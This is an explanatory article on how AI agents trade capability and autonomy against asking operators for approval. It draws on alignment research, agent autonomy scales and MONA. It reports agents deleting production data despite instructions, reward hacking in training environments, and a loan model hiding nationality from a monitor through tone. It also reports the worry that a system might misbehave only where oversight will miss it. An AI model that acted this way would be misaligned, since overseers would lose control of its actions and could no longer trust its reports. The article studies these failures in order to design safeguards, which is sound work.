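# Tradeoffs between capability, autonomy and safety in AI systems that ask human operators before high-risk actions

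## What is traded off when an AI system must ask before acting

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by using other software to run code, edit files, send messages or change records. Many agents ask a person for approval before some of their actions so that the person can stop a serious mistake. Waiting for approval slows the work, and the safeguard is only as good as the person's judgment. Researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend) have worked on how often an agent should ask, and about what, since at least 2014. It became an everyday engineering question once companies gave agents access to live systems.

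A hypothetical AI agent maintains a company's databases by reading logs, rebuilding indexes, copying tables, correcting malformed entries and deleting old files. It takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of which could permanently destroy data. The company could build this agent in three ways.

A company might let its agent act without ever asking for approval. The agent then works through the night at full speed, and nobody spends time supervising it. But if it gets one in fifty of its dangerous actions wrong, the company permanently loses some data once every five days on average.

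If the agent must instead ask about all 1,000 actions, at half a minute per request, the approvals take 500 minutes, or a full working day, and the agent has to wait whenever the operator is unavailable. Every action is put before a person, but 990 of the requests concern harmless chores, and someone who has already approved six hundred that day will probably not read the next one closely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls this danger "meaningless rubber stamping".

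The agent could instead ask only about the ten dangerous actions. The person could review those in five minutes, or spend the same 500 minutes and give each one fifty, enough to check the backups and phone whoever owns the table. This is usually the better choice, but something has to pick out the ten in advance, and a person never reviews a dangerous action that is mistakenly grouped with the 990 harmless ones. Feng and colleagues also list this problem among their open questions, noting that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may still fail to recognise them.

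Orders of that kind can also fail outright. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a coding agent at the American software company PocketOS that had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. During a routine task in the staging environment, where engineers test changes, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and ended up deleting the production database. The founder, Jeremy Crane, the main source for the story, said the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. PocketOS nominally had the selective kind of agent, but the rule was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and evidently nothing outside the agent blocked the command. Nine seconds is also far too short for anyone to intervene,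 so only an approval step before the command could have helped.

An AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The show seems to have had no rule requiring the agent to ask before acting.

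### How often the problem comes up

The figure of one dangerous action in a hundred is made up but plausible. The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its researchers sampled 998,481 actions by customers' agents and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, about 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. These are a model's guesses about one company's customers. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and the researchers could not see what checks customers had built further downstream. Irreversible actions include emailing a customer, so the share that could do serious and permanent harm is presumably well below 0.8%.

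The same study shows people moving away from step-by-step approval when they have the choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced people also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring rather than neglect. That is plausible for ordinary programming, where a mistake takes some minutes to fix, but a person monitoring the agent may not be able to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

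Complex tasks also get less supervision. A person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The researchers suggest this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Terms

The operator is the person the system answers to and asks, whom other writers call the user, overseer, supervisor or mentor. A request is a pause in which the system asks the operator about a proposed action or an open question. Only a small share of requests seek approval. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a vague instruction in 13%, and seeking approval or confirmation in 11%.

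A high-risk action is one that could cause serious harm, especially harm that nobody can undo. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can reverse with acceptable effort or expense. The two categories overlap but are not the same, as the customer email shows. Whether an action is irreversible also depends on more than the command itself. Deleting a table becomes a disaster rather than a nuisance if last night's backup is deleted with it.

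Most of the database agent's ten high-risk actions each day are ones the company wants, such as removing customer records that it no longer has a right to keep. Over 100 days the selective agent makes 1,000 requests, and at the error rate above, 20 of those actions would destroy data that the company needs. Suppose the operator stops 18 of the 20. The catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, is then 90%, and the miss rate, the share that gets through, is 10%. Suppose the operator also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless actions. The false alarm rate is then only 5%, but 49 of the operator's 67 refusals are mistakes. If the agent asked about everything, an operator with the same false alarm rate would block about 5,000 harmless actions over the same period.

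These rates allow a rough comparison between asking about everything and asking selectively. If the method of picking out dangerous actions finds 90% of the harmful ones, and the operator catches 90% of the harmful ones it sends for review, the selective agent's catch rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the company suffers about four losses in 100 days instead of 20. Asking about everything avoids sorting errors, but it protects the data better only if the operator can catch more than 81% of harmful actions while reading a thousand requests a day.

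### Capability and autonomy

Capability is how well a system can find and carry out plans that reach a goal. Autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, even though people tend to conflate it with capability because they delegate more to systems as they improve. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its operator before every action, or let a much weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

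A deployed system at ExxonMobil resembles the invented database agent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate agents on two five-step scales, capability (what an agent can do) and autonomy (what the company allows it to do). Their data-engineering agent can take the instruction "find and fix data gaps", locate the gaps, search the job logs for the cause and start a repair job, all in one run. That puts it at the fourth step for capability. The company holds it to the third step for autonomy, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions, because a careless repair job can corrupt every system that draws on the data. They justify even this much autonomy partly on the grounds that the repairs are reversible. Their own warning that a bad job may lower data quality silently somewhat weakens this argument, because someone has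 to notice an error before it can be reversed.

The opposite mismatch, a weak system with a lot of freedom, is too easy to produce. In the ExxonMobil scheme, capability limits autonomy, but reviewers must apply that rule because nothing in the technology enforces it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system may have broad permissions while performing poorly on long tasks. It also treats access, meaning the channels through which a system can affect anything, as separate from both capability and autonomy. With read-only access, the database agent could run unsupervised forever without deleting a row, but it couldn't repair one either.

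The distinction between autonomy and capability is useful in designing agents, but evaluations don't yet capture it well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics for agents, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose to measure how much help an agent needs from its operator to pass a set of tasks. But a strong model will pass without help, and their procedure would then place it at the highest level of autonomy even if its developer had built it to ask at every turn.

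Distinguishing autonomy from capability helps identify what is traded off. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a system gains autonomy only through less frequent or weaker oversight. Its capability can increase without that reduction. For example, a company whose database agent asks for approval ten times a day could give it a better model and keep the same number of requests.

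### Where the question came from

Two research agendas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of very capable AI, set out the problem. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that no amount of testing alone could justify trust in a system smarter than the people who built it. They described an experiment in which a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution on a simulated board containing only the features that seemed relevant, so testing there would have given no warning. A system smarter than its designers could find many more such solutions, and some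 could be catastrophic.

Soares and Fallenstein's main remedy was a formal theory of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why the system as built can be expected to solve it. Asking operators came later in their agenda, as part of the problem of teaching a machine what people value. Because examples never settle everything, the system should identify questions its training data leave open and ask its operators about them. Soares and Fallenstein did not present these requests as the answer to the limits of testing, but the connection is easy to make, because someone has to judge while the system runs whatever testing cannot settle before deployment.

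In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a team using an advanced system to generate plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might well approve a plan to rent computing power and search broadly through possible remedies, but might reject a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that run fast, efficient experiments and do great damage to the biosphere. Both plans serve the stated goal, and attempts to write "without doing anything drastic" into a formal objective usually reward something else that nobody wanted. The system should therefore "keep humans in the loop", recognise when it has too little experience to make a critical decision safely, and query the operator "only when necessary". Taylor and colleagues described this as a limit on the agent's autonomy, and they had demanding standards in mind, including guarantees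 of zero significant mistakes after a certain period. They also worried that if safety methods fail to keep pace with capability, using these systems safely will be much less efficient than using them unsafely, and an agent that asks too often adds to that inefficiency.

In the 2016 agenda, the system asks because its training data do not determine the right course, whereas the database agent asks because the stakes are high. The database agent should ask even when everything suggests that the table is obsolete. A working system probably needs both triggers, since an agent can be confidently wrong about a deletion and can also be unsure about something trivial. The Parkinson's case also raises the problem of what to show the operator. The team in that example judges whole plans. If it had seen only single steps, the ruinous plan might have reached it as a long series of unremarkable orders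 for laboratory equipment.

A designer makes these decisions in a rough order, because each answer narrows the next. The first decisions are how capable and autonomous the system should be, and what safety guarantee anyone can honestly claim for it. The designer then decides which actions need approval and how the agent will recognize when a task is beyond its abilities. The next questions are why the agent would accept a refusal and whether the operator can judge what it asks. It makes sense to settle all of this before deciding how much an automated reviewer, a second AI model standing in for the operator, may decide, and when the system may act alone.

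## Choosing a place between full autonomy and no more ability than the users

The designer first decides how capable and how autonomous to make the system. The options range from a system that pursues long-term goals without consulting anyone to one that can do nothing its users could not have done themselves. Nick Bostrom named most of the positions in between in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was writing about machines far more capable than people, but the names also fit the agents that companies run today. Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, sorts the positions by how far a system acts to satisfy a set of preferences instead of following fixed rules, and by how much say people keep in what it does.

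### From sovereigns to tools

A sovereign, in Bostrom's terms, is an AI that acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of very long-term objectives. Its builders choose its goals, and it makes every decision after that. Grace points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own would also count. A sovereign version of the database agent might have the standing goal of keeping the company's data accurate, and would decide which tables to keep. It would never wait for an operator's answer, so a tired or dishonest operator could not misdirect it. But if its goals were slightly wrong, people would have no regular opportunity to find out.

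A genie, also called a task-directed system, carries out a high-level command by means it chooses itself, then waits for another. Asked to free two terabytes of disk space, the database agent would choose files, delete them and stop. It could first offer a preview, a description of what it is about to do, so that the operator can object. Grace doubts that previews help as much as they seem to. A plan with large consequences has more details than anyone could read, so the system has to summarise, and it can highlight only the details it already suspects the operator would dislike. If the agent mistakes a table containing the only copy of last year's invoices for scratch work, it will describe the table as scratch work in the preview too.

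Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns. An open-ended order such as "keep our data in good shape from now on" more or less turns a genie into a sovereign.

An oracle only answers questions. A database oracle could write a deletion script and explain it, but a person would have to run it. Bostrom remarks that anyone who wants to tightly confine a genie might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. People must then carry out every step themselves, and a misleading answer, or a good answer that someone misuses, can still do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argued that even an oracle needs goals, contrary to a common belief, because to give good answers it has to choose what to learn, what to compute and which of countless possible replies to produce.

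A tool does not pursue goals. People usually decide when and how to use one, as with a calculator, although some tools run unattended, such as a script that compresses old tables every midnight. Tools like this are predictable, but they suit only work in which the designer can make nearly every decision in advance.

A system at the far end of the range has no more ability than its users. They could have thought of any plan it proposes, so given time they can check it. The system saves labour, but it never finds a repair that its users would have missed. It is hard to match a system's ability to that of its users exactly. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that people differ too much for there to be a single human level, and that a system would be far above any such level in some respects and well below it in others. A system with modest ability can also still cause ordinary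 accidents. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, which required only access and a command that any junior engineer could have typed.

These positions are harder to rank by safety than they appear. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less imitate the others. If someone runs all of an oracle's scripts without reading them, the oracle is in effect a genie. A genie's safety depends on who commands it, so a well-built sovereign could conceivably be safer than a genie with a reckless owner.

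| Position | Who decides | Safety it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | The system, once its builders have set its goals | It does not depend on an operator's attention or good intentions | The goals must be right from the start, because nobody routinely checks the decisions |
| Task-directed system (genie) | The operator sets each task and the system chooses the means | Tasks end, and the operator can answer questions or object along the way | The operator's time, and the temptations of commanding a powerful system |
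| Oracle | The operator, with the system's answers as advice | The system cannot act on anything directly | People carry out every step, and bad answers can still mislead them |
| Tool | The operator, or the designer in advance | It pursues no goals | It handles only a limited range of work |
| System no smarter than its users | The operator, who may delegate some steps | The operator can in principle check every plan | Every solution that the users could not have found |

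### Why a task-directed system may be easier to make safe

Yudkowsky argues for task-directed systems in *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on Arbital, a website where he set out much of his thinking about alignment. The entry defines such a system as a general AI that follows a series of orders from people, each limited in scope. An order is limited if the system can finish it with a bounded amount of effort. "Paint this car pink" qualifies, but "make the world as pink as possible" does not, because more effort would always bring a better result and the system would never have a reason to stop.

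The most obvious advantage of a task-directed system is that it can ask its operator questions before and during a task, although it must first recognise that a situation is ambiguous. It also does not need to be as powerful as possible. Designers can try to limit it to the ability its tasks require, whereas a sovereign AI with open-ended goals would presumably improve itself without limit.

The goal is also easier to describe. Explaining "cure cancer" to a machine in a way that rules out killing the patients is difficult, but probably less difficult than explaining everything that people value. Yudkowsky thought the change might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

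His argument was about machines that could transform the world, but part of it applies to present agents with little change. An operator can inspect the result once an agent finishes a task such as "rebuild this index", but an order such as "keep queries fast" has no end point, and the agent could always find one more table to archive.

Arbital emphasises the moral hazard of task-directed systems. The builders of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, but the operators of a task-directed system control something powerful for as long as they use it. The system's actions are also no wiser than its orders. Yudkowsky advised researchers to think about sovereigns first because he expected this to produce a fuller list of problems to check against any particular task-directed design.

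### Asking the operator or predicting the answer

The entry led to a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI systems from human judgments. Christiano objected that a task-directed system needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, which "will rapidly become impractical". He also expected the decisions to multiply, because people would need advice from other AI systems to decide well, and those systems would need human decisions of their own. If each decision requires five more, a single choice leads to 125 decisions at the third layer alone.

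Christiano proposed that the system predict what its operator would say. He starts with any task-directed system that works safely with a person involved. Whenever that system would consult its operator, the modified version, which he called a pseudo-genie, does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the answer and acts as if the operator had given it.

He claimed that this system will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original system would have failed catastrophically too. He also made a stronger claim that, if the operator behaves sensibly, only a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong could cause a catastrophe that the original system would have avoided. He set aside one exception, in which the system believes it is inside a simulation and therefore makes bizarre predictions.

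Both claims rested on Christiano's expectation that prediction errors would be mostly harmless. He thought a system that misjudged its operator would do something regrettable for a while, but would not start pursuing an alien goal. It also would not need a subtle theory of human values to predict that people will not give orders that lead to their own deaths.

Yudkowsky replied that some of what people want is much easier to teach than the rest. A cautious system could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to affect anything needlessly, and would report any large effects it expected for someone to check. Some of the checks and caution would be pointless, but the system would not need to predict "harm" so reliably that checking became unnecessary.

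He also argued that a disaster can happen even when the system correctly predicts what its operator would approve. A system that searches for plans its operator will approve may find a lethal one that the operator would approve by mistake.

He conceded more about the pseudo-genie itself. He accepted the weaker claim with some conditions, such as that operators answer the hundredth question the same way whether or not they have seen the previous 99. But he doubted that the systems people would want to build could predict reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the machine cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the machine predicts red for the tenth, which contains white ones. The error seems absurd to the person, although the machine's inference was reasonable given its data. Cases like this are the reason for keeping a person involved.

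In another of his examples, the operator would object in only one round out of a hundred. The best guess in any given round is that there will be no objection, so a system that always makes the best guess never predicts one. Over all hundred rounds, missing that objection could be catastrophic.

The database agent shows how this could happen. Over 100 days, its operator answers 1,000 requests and refuses 67, of which 18 are harmful. A predictor that always predicted "yes" would agree with the operator about 93% of the time and have a catch rate of zero. If the agent also sent a random 5% of requests to the operator, the operator would see on average one of the 20 harmful actions.

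The system does not have to act on the likeliest reply. Christiano suggested training a classifier to pick out instructions to which a person would have even a 1% chance of objecting vigorously. This would fix the arithmetic if the classifier's probabilities were accurate. But the database operator refuses nearly 7% of requests overall, so an agent that asked whenever it saw at least a 1% chance of any refusal would save time only if it could confidently recognise most of the harmless requests. Its probabilities would also have to be reliable in unfamiliar cases, which is the same problem as with the tenth barrel.

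By the end, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that a system able to predict its operator reliably would not need to ask most of its questions. They still disagreed about whether useful systems would have that ability when it mattered, and about how dangerous small flaws would be. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle that one faulty seal can destroy. Christiano did not think that small structural flaws add up to disaster in that way, and he regarded removing the operator as about one step in ten of his research programme. The central disagreement is partly empirical, since it depends on how often a predictor is wrong in precisely the cases where the operator would have refused, but the exchange contains no experiments.

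### Training agents to take only steps the operator can foresee

Christiano wanted to reduce how often a system asks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) instead restricts the plans that a system learns. It addresses a problem with reinforcement learning, a training method that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. This training can produce strategies that earn high reward but that the developers would reject if they understood them, a failure known as reward hacking. When a hack takes several steps, an operator may see nothing wrong with any of them.

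Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the steps after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later trick possible. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards and maximises

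r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is the operator's estimate of how much the current step improves the prospects of the whole task. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight has to come from the operator. A step that looks pointless to the operator earns no approval, whatever it might have made possible later.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards. In one environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the first model to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if the task is to count certain items in a list, a test might check only that an empty list gives zero, and a program that always returns zero will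 pass. The measured scores rose while the programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower measured scores but better programs.

Another environment simulated loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor detected almost none of this. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced this model's performance but did not affect the MONA model, which scored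 about as well as possible without using nationality.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pass hidden information from one step to the next, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring caused the concealment.

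The simplest environment was a grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. As the researchers gradually lengthened the planning horizon, the agent tended to perform better but hacked the reward more often.

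MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as a program that lists the expected answer to every test. Approval also has to be based on what the operator expects to happen, not on observed results. When the researchers based it on how a fixed copy of the model later decided each loan, the hidden signalling returned.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA model did not write trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that the scoring model was instructed to judge correctness but probably also gave fuller tests higher scores. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. So the method seems to need an operator who has at least a vague sense that something looks odd. Filan also raised an objection from another researcher, Richard Ngo, that operators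 approve a step by imagining where it leads, and they may be wrong. For example, someone might approve the opening paragraph of a book because they imagine it becoming a bestseller, when the AI is writing propaganda.

MONA's design causes the loss of capability. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An operator who could not see the point of the move would not have approved it, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce a similar move.

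How much capability a system loses depends on how the operator judges each step. In the strictest version, the operator approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which comes close to limiting the system to its users' ability. In a looser version, the operator judges how useful the step is if the agent continues the task. An agent could then surpass its operator, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. If the operator waits for the real outcome and rewards that, the agent can again learn the full range of strategies, including those that hack the reward.

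The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because those systems could do only limited harm. They advised closer monitoring instead, except where even rare, disguised failures are intolerable. An agent that can destroy a company's only records comes fairly close to that exception, although none of the three environments resembles its work.

### The dispute over full autonomy

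Both task-directed systems and MONA give up some speed or ability so that people stay involved. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tradeoff is worthwhile. The researchers, at the AI company Hugging Face, collected descriptions of agents from research, industry surveys, product pages and news reports. They then considered how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change as people hand over more control. They concluded that handing over more control could increase or reduce efficiency, but would only increase the risks to safety, security and privacy.

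Their main safety argument is that harmless operations can combine into a harmful whole, which makes it hard to write adequate rules in advance. An agent that can write and run new code keeps creating processes that the rules don't cover. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This example gives only limited support for human control, because those people had independent information to check against, while an operator who sees only the agent's own account of a deletion does not.

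Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which agents become more helpful with each level of autonomy. They also classify arguments rather than measure harm. The more defensible conclusion is that giving up the last means of control over a mostly autonomous agent adds little benefit and removes the chance to stop it.

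Aguirre, a physicist, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality (the breadth of what a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does it). A robotic lawn mower is autonomous, but neither general nor intelligent. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one thing and does nothing unless someone uses it. Neither is hard to control. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high levels of all three properties, by capping the computing power developers may use and making them strictly liable for the harm such systems cause. He wants developers to build powerful tools instead, but is open to more sovereign systems once people know how to make them safely.

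This analysis gives a designer more options than a single scale of autonomy does. The company could let its database agent work overnight and still reduce the danger by denying it email, web access and the ability to install software. The underlying language model would remain as general as before, so the agent would be restricted only while those permissions were withheld.

The case for full autonomy rests mostly on speed and competition. Where faster decisions win, an agent that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. In financial trading, algorithms already place orders faster than anyone could approve them. *Superintelligence 15* extends the argument to supervision in general, suggesting that well-supervised systems may be unable to compete with more autonomous ones even if the supervision is worthwhile, especially when it mostly guards against rare disasters. Because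 those disasters are rare, a company that skips supervision will look more efficient in nearly every year.

Human involvement can also make the result worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the information is too complex for people to follow, their corrections may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They also think full autonomy may be justified in closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world. In other settings, they think the risks may usually outweigh the benefits. Mitchell and colleagues report that some supporters of autonomous systems hope these systems would compensate for human error and irrationality.

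Competition explains why companies will build such systems, but it does not make them safer. Speed can also make mistakes worse. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms reacted to one another and sent American share prices plunging within minutes. The pressure to compete is also partly self-fulfilling, since companies hurry because they expect their rivals to.

An agent can also keep most of the advantage of speed without full autonomy. The database agent can take its harmless actions at once and ask only about the ten dangerous ones. The serious drawback is delay, since a request made at two in the morning may wait seven hours for an answer. That is tolerable for deleting old files but could be ruinous during an attack on the company's systems. The argument for letting an agent act alone is strongest where waiting also does irreversible damage.

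### Where current agents sit

Researchers have been placing machines on scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the person's role:

- **Operator:** the person directs the work and the agent helps on request. (The word has a narrower meaning here than usual.)
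- **Collaborator:** the person and the agent plan and work together, and the person can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks for the person's expertise and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the person only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the person can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

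Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, based on how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, selects which functions to run, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The same product can rank very differently on the two scales. A coding agent that writes a program and asks permission before running it has the ability that Mitchell and colleagues associate with full autonomy, but it may rank only at the consultant or approver level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

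Differing definitions also explain some contradictory statements about how autonomous AI agents have become. In 2025, Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at the collaborator level. They placed the general-purpose agent Manus and the coding agent Devin at the approver level, and The AI Scientist, which automates research, at the observer level. Yet *Defining AI Agents* reports in 2026 that fully autonomous agents are not in operation. Under one of the scales it reviews, a system is fully autonomous only if it can perform all tasks without oversight, a far higher standard than completing one kind of project alone.

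By the less demanding standard, leading agents in 2026 mostly seem to operate around the consultant and approver levels, with some tasks running unattended. ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent is close to the approver level because a person must approve its consequential actions. Claude Code spans several levels, depending on whether people approve each action or turn on full automatic approval. Even with automatic approval, it does not quite reach the observer level because people can interrupt and redirect it. In Bostrom's terms, most of these agents are genies, since they carry out an order and then wait for the next one.

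An agent's level of autonomy depends on its settings and permissions as well as its model. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever any of these changed enough to affect the agent's behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent gains a tool for manipulating a database and may then need approval in situations that could not have arisen before.

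## Stating a safety guarantee, and why autonomy makes it hard to keep

Certificates like these would have to be based on a safety guarantee, a statement of how often or how badly a system can fail and the assumptions behind that claim. Suppose the company with the database agent wants to promise customers that the agent will not lose their data. That promise could mean few errors on average, few errors with high probability, or no serious errors after a certain point.

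### What each kind of guarantee assumes

The easiest safety guarantee to support is a low average error rate, and much of machine learning theory aims at it. For a program that learns while it works, researchers usually ask whether its average shortfall per decision, compared with a good fixed strategy, shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this standard allows any number of mistakes, however costly. Suppose an agent deletes tables from a company's database, and the number of wrong deletions is the square root of the total. After 10,000 deletions it has made 100 wrong ones, or 1%. After a million it has made 1,000, or 0.1%. The error rate has fallen tenfold, but the company has lost another 900 tables. A low average error rate is therefore a useful guarantee only if the company can recover from each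 mistake.

A company that promises few errors with high probability sets a maximum error rate and states how confident it is that the agent stays below it. For example, it might be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than one in 10,000 risky actions wrong. These two numbers are easy to confuse, but more testing can raise the confidence to 99.9% without changing how often the agent makes errors.

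The evidence for such a ceiling usually comes from tests, so the promise assumes that the agent will meet the same kinds of cases in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The car's failure rate in similar conditions is then probably below one per million miles, though a single run without failures is fairly weak evidence for that.

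Some statistical methods produce a short list of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. Taylor and colleagues considered this insufficient where a single error could be disastrous. With ten risky actions a day, the list would omit the right answer about once every two days.

The strictest guarantee is that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Theorists have proved such guarantees for learners that ask for help whenever their remaining candidate explanations disagree, provided that one of those explanations is correct. A database agent would therefore need at least one correct rule about which tables matter among its candidates. A merger that changes which records the company needs could make all of those rules wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover the period before the mistakes stop, when somebody has to protect the data in another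 way.

### How small errors add up

The database agent takes 3,650 high-risk actions a year. If each goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one disaster in the year is

1 − (1 − p)³⁶⁵⁰

For an agent that takes 10 risky actions a day, even an error rate of one in 10,000 gives about a 31% chance of at least one error in a year. Keeping that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 363,000.

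Plaut and colleagues use the same multiplication to define success. They score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which equals its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The steps do not have to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on no catastrophe having happened yet.

An average error rate is not the same as the chance of a disaster in a given year, and it can mislead when errors share a cause. For example, an agent might work perfectly except on one day in 10,000, when it misreads a setting and gets all ten risky actions wrong. It still errs once in 10,000 actions on average, but the chance of a disaster in any given year is under 4%, compared with 31% if the errors were independent. However, when a disaster does happen, the company loses ten tables.

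The agent in the earlier example got one risky action in fifty wrong. Reaching one in 363,000 means cutting that error rate by a factor of about 7,000. An operator who catches 90% of the harmful actions cuts it by a factor of ten. A second reviewer with the same catch rate cuts it by another factor of ten, but only if the two fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for redundant components, such as a car's camera and radar. Two reviewers who both rely on the agent's own description of a table do not fail independently.

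Error rates this low are also hard to measure. An agent that errs once in 10,000 risky actions would complete a 1,000-case benchmark without a mistake about 90% of the time, and one that errs once in 363,000 would almost always do so. The benchmark can hardly distinguish a yearly risk of 31% from one of 1%. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a more worrying reason why small benchmarks fail. A system that intends to subvert supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably miss it.

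### Why trial and error does not work

Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what works. This is fine when mistakes are minor, such as rebuilding indexes in an order that slows some queries, but not when they do permanent harm, such as deleting a table that is still needed. Plaut and colleagues call the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by acting, because any untried action could turn out very well or disastrously and the agent cannot predict which. Learning theory usually avoids the problem by assuming that no action does permanent harm, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt.

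A company can come close to such a reset by giving the agent a copy of its databases to practise on, where it could learn which commands corrupt an index. But the copy does not include the accountant who opens a forgotten table every April, so the agent could not learn there that the table matters. Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to meet real-world situations that its training did not include.

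It is also hard to learn about risk from the outcomes of real deletions, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. A deletion with a one-in-ten chance of disaster looks like a success nine times out of ten, so an agent that learns from outcomes may become more reckless with experience.

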